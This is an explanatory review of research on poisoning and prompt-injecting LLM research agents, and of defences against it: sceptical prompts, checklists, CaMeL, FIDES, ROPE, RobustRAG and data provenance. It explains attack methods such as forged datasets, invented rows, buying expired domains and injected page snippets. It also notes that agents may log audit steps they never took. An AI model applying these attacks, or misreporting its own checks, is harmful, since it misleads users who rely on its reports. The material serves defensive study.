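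The explanation is plausible, but differences of four or five points may be due to chance, because each rate comes from only 100 tasks. When Zhu and colleagues compared DeerFlow with WebThinker on the same 100 tasks, a five-point gap had a p-value of 0.49, and even a ten-point gap was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The drop from 76% to 57% with the verification prompt is much less likely to be due to chance.

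That is a substantial gain for a paragraph that anyone can paste into a prompt, but even the model that did best still reached the false conclusion in more than a third of its reports. One reason may be that the instruction allows an agent to rely on a claim if a primary source supports it. The false documents in this test looked like primary sources, so an agent could follow the instruction exactly and still adopt the false conclusion. The provenance audit requires more than a primary source, and fewer attacks succeeded against it. However, the two experiments used different models, materials and scoring, so their percentages do not show how much better the audit is.

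### The same models, asked directly

Before the MisKnow-Agent experiment, five models with web search judged whether the central claim of each document was real. All five classed all 5,933 documents as misleading. The research agents later ran on three of those models and adopted the false conclusions in more than half of their reports, which seems to contradict the earlier judgments.

The unanimity is partly a product of the method. If any of the five models classed a document as real, the system rewrote and resubmitted it, and Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that all five classed as false. The 100% figure therefore does not measure how reliably the models spot false documents.

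The models also had an easier task as verifiers. Each received one document, one question and a warning that synthetic collections often contain forged web addresses. They had to class a claim as misleading if a search found nothing to support it. That rule works well on invented claims, but a true result that only one obscure paper reports might fail it too. The collection contained only false documents, so it cannot show how often this would happen. A research agent, by contrast, has to answer a question using many documents, and nobody asks it whether any particular document is genuine.

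The evidence also differed. The verifiers searched the open web, where the researchers had not published the false documents, while the second agent in the defence experiment searched the pool that contained them. The same model, given the same question about the same claim, could therefore find no support on the web but three apparent research papers in the pool.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the agents fail because nobody asks them about each document, a checklist that includes that question should help a great deal. If they fail because the available evidence is contaminated, the checker needs a separate, cleaner source, which no change to the prompt's wording can provide. Running the second agent with open-web search would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues report results only for the shared pool. Another benchmark, *DRNOISE* (2026), tests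 more directly whether agents keep checking once they have an attractive answer.

### Do expert personas improve accuracy?

Telling a model that it is an expert is perhaps the most popular instruction, but its effect on factual accuracy is small and unreliable. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks covering factual questions, reasoning and mathematics. The expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, and lowered accuracy in the rest. Irrelevant details were more harmful. Adding a name or a favourite colour to the prompt could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

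*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports worse results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least three with two dice correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a mathematics expert persona it claimed that nine of the 36 outcomes fell below three. The six models tested included Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are far smaller than the models in current research agents, so the loss in those agents may be a different size.

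However, Hu and colleagues also found that personas strengthen behaviour that models learn from training to follow instructions, such as keeping to a format or refusing harmful requests. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. This may help explain why the scientist persona made agents flag poisoned data more often. Describing an honest and rigorous scientist adds no knowledge about police stops or hip fractures, but it may make the model more likely to express doubt, much as the safety monitor persona made refusals more likely.

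Personas may also make models worse at following checklists. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to real requests with and without the role that the user had assigned. With a persona, most of the eight models gave answers with more expert depth and more complete procedures. But all eight became worse at following explicit instructions, by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked compliance with these instructions, which included word counts, required keywords and fixed closing phrases. Compliance fell most for rules about the content of the answer.

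The answers with personas also contained more unsupported specifics, such as statistics, institutions and citations. That difference disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, so the personas seem to have caused it mainly by making the answers longer. An invented citation is still just as harmful to the reader of a research report.

Nobody has shown that a persona makes an agent skip steps in a provenance audit. The audit performed well with a persona, and checking a dataset's origin is a different kind of instruction from avoiding commas. Still, the findings of Ji and colleagues are a good reason to test the audit without the persona, which Gyevnár and colleagues did not do.

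### Sceptical prompts and what a model already knows

The idea of warning a model about its sources predates research agents. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared a neutral prompt with a sceptical one in systems that answer short factual questions from a database. They added five false passages for each question. The sceptical prompt invited the model to give its own answer if it judged the retrieved text incorrect or misleading.

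The researchers scored the answers by F1, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, up to a maximum of 100%. With one common search component, the sceptical prompt raised GPT-4's score from 44.9% to 70.0% and GPT-4o's from 67.7% to 83.0%. GPT-3.5's score fell from 40.8% to 39.2%, and the smallest Llama model gained only about three points. These results are the best evidence that instructions become more useful as models improve. When the retrieved passages were correct, the sceptical prompt did no significant harm.

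The sceptical prompt worked by making the model rely on its own memory. One of the test questions was how many episodes a season of a television series had, which a large model may well remember. Even with this prompt, the models did worse with poisoned retrieval than with no retrieval. They also expressed uncertainty less often, because the prompt encouraged them to choose an answer. When the evidence conflicts, a research report needs to express that uncertainty.

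*DisarmRAG* (2025) later tested similar prompts against five poisoning methods, including that of Zou and colleagues. One prompt instructed the model to check the context for false information, and another to use its knowledge of the world. The paper describes the resulting self-correction as a general and robust ability of language models, which earlier attacks had not taken into account, but its main purpose was to develop an attack that disables this ability.

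The contrast with the MisKnow-Agent results probably has much to do with what the models had learned in training. A model that has learned the correct number of episodes can reject a false one, but it has nothing to check a supposed new method or an unfamiliar survey result against. The tenth sleeping-pill dataset is an intermediate case. A model may have learned that sedatives tend to increase the risk of falls, but it cannot recall the correct fracture records for a particular group of patients. It has to check those records against the other nine datasets, so telling it to compare the datasets is more useful than telling it to doubt them.

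### How many rules can a model keep?

A checklist can only work if the model follows it, and longer lists are harder to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 simple rules at once, such as using or avoiding particular words. With 80 or more rules, no response from any model followed them all. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its rules were about wording rather than evidence, but the drop in compliance with longer lists fits earlier studies.

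This does not mean that the models ignored most of the rules. If a model follows each rule with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that it follows all N is

P(all rules followed) = q^N

With q = 0.97, a model would follow every rule on a list of five in 86% of responses, but every rule on a list of 80 in only 9%. By this reasoning, the five checks of the provenance audit are manageable, but a model would almost never complete a list meant to cover every known form of forgery.

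The five checks add to the rules already in the agent's standard system prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) counted an average of 5.1 such rules in real prompts from two public collections, and found that models had trouble following many at once. Research agents work in long sessions with many tool calls, which makes this even harder.

The best place for a rule depends on the model. When Eliav tested 160 rules, putting them in the system prompt instead of the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of long conversations, a system prompt that explained the task helped Gemini 3 Pro most, while Llama 4 did slightly better without it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that explicitly asking models to follow instructions better did not improve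 performance, and that some personas reduced reliability by up to 8.2%. A checklist that works in one agent therefore needs to be retested in another, and probably after a major update too.

### A record that someone can inspect

The main objection to all these defences is that the model can ignore them. A user who asks for caution and receives a confident report cannot tell whether the agent checked its sources and found them sound, or never checked. Zhu and colleagues' verification prompt makes this worse, because in it they instruct the agent not to mention the instructions unless the user asks about its method.

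A mandatory checklist is a partial answer. If the agent must perform five named checks and record a score for each, a skipped check leaves a visible gap. In the sleeping-pill case, the doctor could see that the agent had scored the tenth dataset poorly for consistency with related data, and could ask why it used the file anyway. The scores also help researchers improve the procedure. Gyevnár and colleagues could trace their false alarms to the way agents merged the five scores only because the agents had recorded each score separately.

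The model writes this record, however, and can report steps it did not take. One undefended agent in that experiment credited the poisoned dataset with a citation that belonged to the original, and an audited agent could make the same mistake in the publications check and give a high score as a result. Readers can therefore trust the scores more when they can check them against the log of tool calls, which the surrounding program keeps. If the agent reports comparing three datasets, the log should contain three downloads and the code that computed the ratios.

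A complete log shows that the agent carried out the steps, but not that it drew the right conclusion from them. If a forged paper passes for a primary source, it will look like one in the log too. Someone also has to read the log, and a doctor who wanted a quick answer is unlikely to go through several hundred tool calls. If she does, the agent saves her less time. A short program can do part of the reading, such as counting downloads and looking for missing scores. If that program also holds back the report until every required step appears in the log, the checklist is partly enforced from outside the model.

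## The case for limits enforced outside the model

A program that holds back a report until the log is complete works even if the model ignores its instructions. Supporters of structural defences want every important safeguard to work this way, because anything a language model reads can affect what it does next. Training and warnings make an attack less likely to succeed, but nobody can show that they hold against every possible text. Supporters therefore argue that designers should assume an attacker has already misled the model, and use the surrounding software to limit the damage.

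Making an attack less likely to succeed may not be enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists each planted document 99% of the time, independently, it has only a 37% chance of resisting all of a hundred such documents. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore call for deterministic guarantees in critical fields such as banking and medicine. A deterministic rule treats an action the same way however the attacker words the text that prompted it.

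Some supporters still rely on a model's judgement for some decisions. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues accept that fixed rules cannot settle every security decision, but they would ask the model only narrow questions about structured material, such as whether a proposed change of plan looks malicious, and would not show it raw web pages.

Nearly all designs that enforce limits outside the model aim to stop prompt injection. How well they protect against false data depends on where that data ends up.

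### CaMeL separates planning from reading

The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, one that acts and one that reads.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with the small task of finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and sending him a message about a meeting. CaMeL would proceed as follows.

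1. A planning model receives the user's request and none of the channel's content. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns an email address, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
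4. The interpreter keeps a tag on every value, called a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it. The tag on the address shows that it came from the channel.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

If an attacker posts an order in the channel to delete all files, the planning model never reads it, and the quarantined model cannot carry it out. But the attacker might post that Bob's address has changed. The quarantined model may then return the attacker's address in the correct format, and the program will try to use it. Separating the two models does not prevent this, which is why CaMeL also needs tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, describes a similar case in which an address that the quarantined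 model extracts from an untrusted email stays marked as untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will block the message.

The post about Bob's address is an attack by content. CaMeL can stop it because the false address would be used as the recipient of a message, and a policy covers recipients. The same policy would block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, so someone would have to confirm the address.

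### What CaMeL achieves on AgentDojo

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that this type of defence reduces task completion on the same benchmark by up to 30%. They also consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts a blocked action as a failure, although in practice a person could approve the action and let the agent continue.

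The protection also depends on the interpreter and the policies being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python, because features such as exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect and change itself) make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built CaMeLoT, which also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the program into a map of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool tests that map against rules about the order of actions. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The map includes some loop behavior that the program can't produce, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

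Their rules concern matters such as confirming a security alert before disconnecting a computer. A research team could write one for evidence in the same notation:

A[ ¬write_conclusion U compare_datasets ]

A rule could require the agent to compare the datasets before it writes a conclusion, on every possible path through its plan. A plan without the comparison would never start, so the system would enforce this step of the provenance audit instead of relying on the model to carry it out.

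### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a long-established technique in computer security. The software labels every piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two labels for integrity, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). If the agent derives z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U

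The symbol ⊔ stands for the combination of two labels. A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Before a consequential action, such as sending a message or changing a file, the software checks the labels on the decision and its arguments, and it can block the action unless they are trusted. (Labels for confidentiality work similarly and prevent secrets from leaking.)

These rules would soon prevent an agent from doing much if they were applied strictly. Once it had read one web page, its whole conversation would be untrusted, and so would every later decision. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its content, or ask an isolated model a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then the conversation becomes untrusted and the software restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

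FIDES takes into account whether the isolated model's answer has a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, too little for a hidden command, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it even if it came from an untrusted page.

FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Hiding data in variables was not enough on its own, because practical attacks succeeded when the policies were switched off. With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

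Kolluri and colleagues later built PRUDENTIA on FIDES. In PRUDENTIA, the agent is given the labels and policies, so it can choose steps that the software will allow. When nobody was available to approve actions, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It can also prompt the user to endorse an untrusted document, which the software then treats as trusted. This avoids repeated requests for approval, but the label is then only as reliable as the user's judgement. If a doctor endorsed the "corrected" sleeping-pill file, the software would treat its false data as trusted.

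### Research needs a plan that can change

A research agent often cannot choose its next step until it has read something. The doctor's agent might find a file labelled as a corrected edition, look for the original, and then find a paper about how the data were collected. A CaMeL program can contain loops and branches, but the planning model has to write them all before the agent has read any of the files. For this reason, *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as incompatible with open-ended agents.

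AgentDojo hardly tests this weakness. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues note that only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. They add that a fixed plan can fail even without an attack, for instance when software it relies on is missing.

AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 tasks, requires much more replanning. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDyn with four models, and CaMeL completed no tasks. They were testing it against their own system, and three of the five researchers also helped create AgentDyn, so an independent test would be valuable. Still, one would expect an agent that must write its plan in advance to do very poorly on this benchmark.

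AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, keeps the plan flexible by delegating reading to worker agents. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call, and workers can start others. Only values in an agreed format return to the main agent, and a program checks the format. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, and the agent completed 64.36% of tasks when no attack was present, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent. Most of the protection came from this isolation, since attacks succeeded only 2.19% of the time without the system's additional checks.

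ROPE instead lets the agent read everything and change its plan freely, but restricts the values it may use in actions. Before the task starts, a model that sees only trusted input decides where the value of each sensitive argument may come from. The permitted sources are the request itself, any source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, and the user's own protected records. When the agent tries to act, a program with no model in it checks that the exact value appears in a permitted source. If a user asks the agent to send Lily a summary, it may use the address from Lily's verified email, but not one from a web page.

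On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced attack success to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and agents completed up to 84% as many tasks as they did with no defence. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 49.6% to 0.3%, and task completion fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. ROPE's main drawback is that it can block a legitimate action when a value the action needs appears only in text that an attacker could have written. In one task, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only on the bill.

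| Design | What the planning model can read | Can the plan change after reading? |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The user's request | No |
| FIDES | Trusted results, and any hidden result it chooses to open | Yes, but opening untrusted text restricts later actions |
| AgentSys | Values in an agreed format from worker agents | Yes |
| ROPE | Everything the agent retrieves | Yes |

AgentSys and ROPE therefore suit open-ended research best. FIDES is also workable, because the agent can still search and read after opening an untrusted file, as these are not consequential actions.

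Newer models resist many of these attacks by themselves, so the defences don't fully account for the low attack rates. Zhao and colleagues tested five recent models on AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, and the models resisted at least 92.78% of attacks without a defence. ClawGuard, which checks each tool call against rules that the user confirms at the start, raised this to 100%.

### A false number is legitimate data

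None of these results shows that the agent will reach a true conclusion. Suppose CaMeL handles the doctor's question. The planning model writes a program that searches for datasets, downloads three, calculates a risk ratio from each and writes a report. The interpreter runs the program as written and tags the ratio of 1.0 with the name of the tenth dataset. No policy blocks that ratio, because the user asked for a report based on public data. The false ratio therefore reaches the report, as a true one would.

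Schlichtkrull makes this objection in *Attacks by Content*, citing the CaMeL paper, which places attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" outside the scope of such defences. He also argues that an agent's openness to persuasion is useful. The agent is supposed to change its conclusions based on what it reads, so a defence that blocked all influence from untrusted data would also stop it from doing research.

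The same gap appears in the other designs. A worker agent in AgentSys could return a false "risk ratio: 1.0", which would still be a valid number. FIDES may allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source because one bit cannot carry a command. But the doctor is asking whether the pill raises the risk of hip fracture, and an untrusted source can give the wrong answer to that question in one bit.

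Ma and colleagues exclude attacks that only mislead the user in the agent's reply. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE under the standard attack on both benchmarks, 23 were of this kind: the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker had promoted. These attacks involved no tool call, so ROPE had nothing to check. ROPE's value check, which demands an exact match, would not suit data analysis either. A risk ratio that the agent calculates from thousands of patient records may not appear in any of them, and the check would then reject it whether or not it was correct.

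Isolation offers some protection against false data. If a worker returned only numbers, the main agent would never read a misleading description like those that influenced some agents in the experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues. But it would also miss clues, such as the tenth dataset being an edited copy of another. The main agent could investigate why the two differ only if the format included the file's origin.

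Schlichtkrull favors automated fact-checking, in which the agent looks for evidence about a claim and its source before relying on them. He tested the idea on 19 models in 60 invented scenarios, ten in each of six areas, including finance and healthcare. In each scenario, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user.

| What the model received with the document | Average share of misleading documents included |
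|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| A sentence refuting the claim | 39% |
| A critical note about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With both kinds of help, eight models rejected every document, while Cohere's Command R+ still included 31.7%. Larger models were not consistently better.

The experiment shows that models often use good evidence when they have it. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and source notes himself, so the experiment does not test whether models can find such evidence. It also does not measure false alarms, because all the documents were misleading. He reports that the best fact-checking systems judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. Making the check mandatory in software would not improve that rate.

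### Can a label require a second source?

Supporters of structural defences can reply that a report is also an action, so a policy could cover it. Costa and colleagues normally leave replies to the user unchecked, but their design allows a check there too. Labelling data as trusted or untrusted would not help, because all public datasets are untrusted. A rule that required trusted data would block every report the doctor might want, and any weaker rule would treat the tenth dataset like the other nine.

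FIDES also supports a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, it merges their lists:

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

With this label, a policy could bar the agent from presenting any figure as a finding if only one party supports it. Suppose the doctor's agent had retrieved only the tenth dataset. The label on the ratio of 1.0 would name only one party, so the software would block the conclusion or attach a warning. The rule would therefore help where a suspicious model might miss the problem because it had no other data for comparison.

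However, the list shows who could have influenced a figure, not whether they agree. If the agent averaged the three ratios, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0, it would get about 1.37. This figure would carry three names and pass the test, although the false data had pulled it down. A better rule would require a separate ratio from each source, and at least two ratios that agree and have no writer in common. The ratios of 1.5 and 1.6 would meet that condition, but 1.0 would not. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on research agents.

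Labels are useful even if they don't block anything. Software that stores them outside the model's context can still attach a source to each figure in the report after the agent has shortened its history. The doctor could then see that the claim of no extra risk came from one recent upload.

### Reading each document alone

Another defense is to change how the agent combines its sources. Normally the model reads all the retrieved documents in one context, where a single persuasive document can affect how it reads the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question several times, each time from a different document or small group of documents. A program then combines the answers.

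Combining free-text answers is harder than counting votes, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of RobustRAG's two methods extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those with high counts. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the documents again.

The other method works while the model is writing. For each new token, the model produces a set of probabilities from each group of documents, and the program combines them. If it averages ten sets, one corrupted group can change the average probability of any token by at most 0.1, because every probability lies between 0 and 1. A token that leads by more than 0.2 therefore stays ahead whatever the attacker writes.

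This limit on influence makes a formal guarantee possible. Let k′ be the number of malicious passages among those the model receives. For a given question, the answer is robust at level τ if

quality(answer) ≥ τ for every possible choice of k′ malicious passages

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, the question and the model's weights. Filters that look for suspicious text offer no such guarantee against an attacker who has studied them. The method can often certify a useful value of τ, but not for every question.

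On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody was attacking, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. It guaranteed a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions. An attack might also fail on the others it normally answered correctly, but there was no guarantee. When the researchers ran real attacks, including the one by Zou and colleagues, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%. They mostly studied attacks with one malicious passage in ten, on models that are now old.

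### One false passage in ten

Voting is the simplest way to combine the answers, and it shows what the guarantee depends on. Suppose the doctor's agent retrieves ten passages about the sleeping pill. Eight say that it raises the risk of hip fracture, and two are irrelevant. An attacker then gets a passage that denies the risk into the results, displacing one of the eight. The model reads each passage alone and answers from it. The two irrelevant passages produce no answer, and the correct answer wins by seven votes to one.

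A false passage gets only one vote, however long, authoritative or persuasive the attacker makes it. This addresses the weakness Zhu and colleagues found, that a single document was often enough to mislead the model.

More generally, let u be the number of useful passages before the attack. In the worst case, each malicious passage displaces a useful one, so the truth gets u − k′ votes and the falsehood gets k′. The truth wins if

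u − k′ > k′, or u > 2k′

If three of the eight passages that contribute votes are malicious, the correct answer still wins by five votes to three. If four are malicious, the vote is tied. This assumes that the model reads every genuine passage correctly and gives no answer when a passage is irrelevant.

For numbers, a program can take the median, the middle value when they are sorted. The ratios 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6 have a median of 1.5 and a mean of about 1.37. As long as most of the datasets are genuine, the median cannot fall outside the range of the genuine values, however extreme the false ones are.

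Xiang, Wu and colleagues mainly assume that useful passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a human could not find the right answer from the passages alone. They consider this assumption realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. It is less safe on a data platform where anyone can upload files and few datasets may match a specialised question. If the doctor's agent retrieves only the tenth dataset, the falsehood wins because it has the only vote.

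### When no single record contains the answer

Voting can also fail when nine of the ten passages are genuine. Suppose that no honest source states whether the pill raises the risk, but four records contain the necessary figures for one region:

- 4,000 older people take the pill.
- 120 of them broke a hip.
- 10,000 older people do not take it.
- 200 of those broke a hip.

The fracture rates are 3% and 2%, so the risk ratio is 1.5. Another five passages are irrelevant, and the tenth falsely states that the pill makes no difference.

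When the model reads each passage alone, it cannot answer the question from any of the four records, because no single figure, such as the number of people who take the pill, is enough to determine their risk. Only the false passage produces an answer, so that answer wins the vote even though the useful passages outnumber the malicious one. At least one benchmark for research agents deliberately spreads the information needed for a correct answer across records in this way.

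Requiring a minimum number of votes would prevent the false answer from winning. RobustRAG's keyword method has a similar effect because it drops keywords that appear in too few answers. But then the doctor gets no answer, although the four records contain one. An ordinary agent that read all ten passages together could at least calculate the ratio and notice the contradiction.

Larger groups help only a little. RobustRAG can put several neighbouring passages in each group, so ten passages in groups of five give two groups. If all four records are in one group and the false passage is in the other, the vote is tied at one each. If the false passage is in the same group as the records, isolation no longer protects the model, which has to judge between them as it would in ordinary retrieval, where all ten passages form a single group.

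*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later design, uses overlapping subsets. In its standard test, the system retrieves eight texts, one of them poisoned, and draws subsets of three. Of the 56 possible subsets, 35 (62.5%) do not contain the poisoned text. With two poisoned texts, only 20 (about 36%) would be clean.

A subset of three texts could never include all four fracture records. Even if three records were enough, only one of the 56 subsets would contain all three, while 21 would contain the false text. *PRA-RAG* combines numerical representations of the texts instead of counting votes, but it would have the same imbalance.

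A program could instead take a separate vote on each of the four figures and then calculate the ratio. The false passage could affect the result only if it also gave one of those figures. But someone must first work out which figures are needed, and in an open-ended task the model has to do this. Each figure would also need several sources, because a vote with only one source offers no protection.

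Voting works only if the sources are independent as well as numerous. Schlichtkrull points out that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together, so a falsehood can receive several votes without any coordinated attack. Honest datasets can mislead in the same way if several copy an error from one survey. A deliberate attacker can upload the same false data from five accounts, and software that counts accounts will record five votes. Signed data could show which institution vouches for each file, which neither labels nor voting can establish from the files themselves.

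## The case for controlling where data come from

A forger who knows what real fracture records look like can invent ones that look the same. Supporters of controlling the data supply conclude that nobody can reliably judge a dataset from its contents, so an agent should receive only data whose origin someone can verify. In the sleeping-pill case, a search limited to files signed by hospitals, statistics offices or known research groups would exclude the tenth dataset, however well the attacker had written its description.

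Controlling the origin of data is attractive because origin is much easier to check than truth. Finding out whether the pill raises the risk of hip fracture may take years of research, but a program can check almost instantly whether a particular hospital signed a particular file. However, a valid signature doesn't make the data true, and a lot of useful data online is unsigned.

### Hashes, signatures and change histories

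A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single patient's record gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A publisher computes the hash H of the original file and posts it. Anyone who later downloads a copy computes the hash again and checks whether

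H(downloaded file) = H(original file)

If the strings match, the copy is identical to the original. If they differ, the hash doesn't show what changed or why. Even saving the same table in another format changes the hash. The published hash must also come from somewhere the attacker cannot alter, because an attacker can easily post a false file along with its hash.

A digital signature connects a file to its publisher. The hospital creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can then use the public key to check that

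Verify(public key, H(file), signature) = true

This shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. Attackers can create keys too, so the reader also needs to know that the public key belongs to the hospital. Certificate authorities, organisations that verify who owns a key, usually confirm this.

A link to a dataset's page often leads to whatever file is there today, which may differ from the one an earlier report used. A versioned identifier avoids this problem by referring to one fixed version. Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, gives each version of a dataset its own DOI, the kind of permanent reference that journals give to papers. The identifier doesn't prevent changes to the file, so readers rely on the repository to preserve it. If they also have the file's hash, they can check that it hasn't changed.

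A signed change history covers the whole series of editions. Each entry describes a change and includes the hash of the previous entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, changeᵢ, authorᵢ)

Whoever makes a change signs the entry's hash, hᵢ. If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash changes and the next entry no longer matches it. Someone who held all the keys could still rebuild and re-sign the entire history, so an outside party should keep a copy of the latest hash.

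| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the publisher hashed | Who the publisher is |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this file | Whether the signer was honest and kept the key safe |
| Versioned identifier | Which edition a report used | Whether the repository preserved that edition |
| Signed history | Who signed each change, and in what order | Whether the changes were correct |

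None of these four checks can show that the fracture data are true, because a file from a hospital that miscoded its records would pass them all.

### An altered copy and an invented extension

The tenth sleeping-pill dataset is an altered copy of one of the other nine, described as a corrected edition. Its hash won't match the original's, but that alone doesn't show tampering, because a real correction would change the hash too. The missing signature is more useful evidence, because the original publisher would normally sign a real correction and record it in the dataset's history. The tenth dataset has no entry in that history either. A program could then compare the two files row by row and list the altered fracture records.

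Suppose the attacker takes a genuine dataset covering 2010 to 2021, adds invented rows for 2022 to 2025 in which the pill makes no difference, and publishes the result. If someone compares this file with the original, every old row will match. The original has no rows for the later years to check the new ones against, and the matching rows may even make the whole file look more reliable. Some of the poisoned datasets that Gyevnár and colleagues made also contained invented rows.

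The agent could look for the original publisher's signature on the new rows, or for independent data on the same years. If neither exists, a strict rule would reject the file, but it would also reject an honest extension by a university group whose key the agent didn't recognise, even if that were the only source of recent data.

### What data platforms and official guidance offer

Platforms already provide some of these tools. GitHub and Hugging Face store projects using Git, a version-control system that links each change to the previous one by hash and lets authors sign their changes. Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets, has a field for each file's hash. These features help an agent confirm that it has the same file as an earlier user. They don't stop a stranger from uploading false hospital data, and the stranger's project can have a consistent history too.

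The most prominent official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend using authoritative sources where possible and keeping a signed record of changes that people can add to but not rewrite. They advise publishers to sign original data and anyone who revises the data to sign the revision. They advise users to check the hashes of files they download and discard files that fail. They also suggest that users consider requiring data providers to certify that their datasets contain no known compromised data.

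Most of this advice concerns data for training models, but some of it also applies to research agents. Many large training collections are lists of web addresses, some of which have expired. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the files there. According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy enough of these addresses to poison a collection for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. A research agent faces the same danger when it follows an old link from a paper to its data, but a hash of the original data in the paper would reveal the replacement.

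The agencies also acknowledge that provenance has limits. Content credentials, which are cryptographically secured records of a file's creator and edits, cannot by themselves show whether the content is "true". Data crawled from the open web usually have no curated original to hash. The agencies consider it insufficient to decide ad hoc which domains to trust for such data, so they recommend relying on agreement among many websites. But this is a form of voting, and it fails if the websites copy one another.

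### Thirteen words on an editable page

The simplest way to control sources is to list the websites that the agent may use, or those it may not. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested the second option in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). They first measured how much research agents rely on pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. They gave the open-source agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cryptocurrency.

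User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The same pages often came up for different questions on a topic. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. Someone who altered such a page could therefore influence many reports without knowing how users would word their questions.

The researchers tested this without changing any real page. Their software intercepted the search results and, for each agent and topic, added about 13 words to the snippet of the user-generated page that the agent retrieved most often. The added text promoted an invented product, business or service.

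| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
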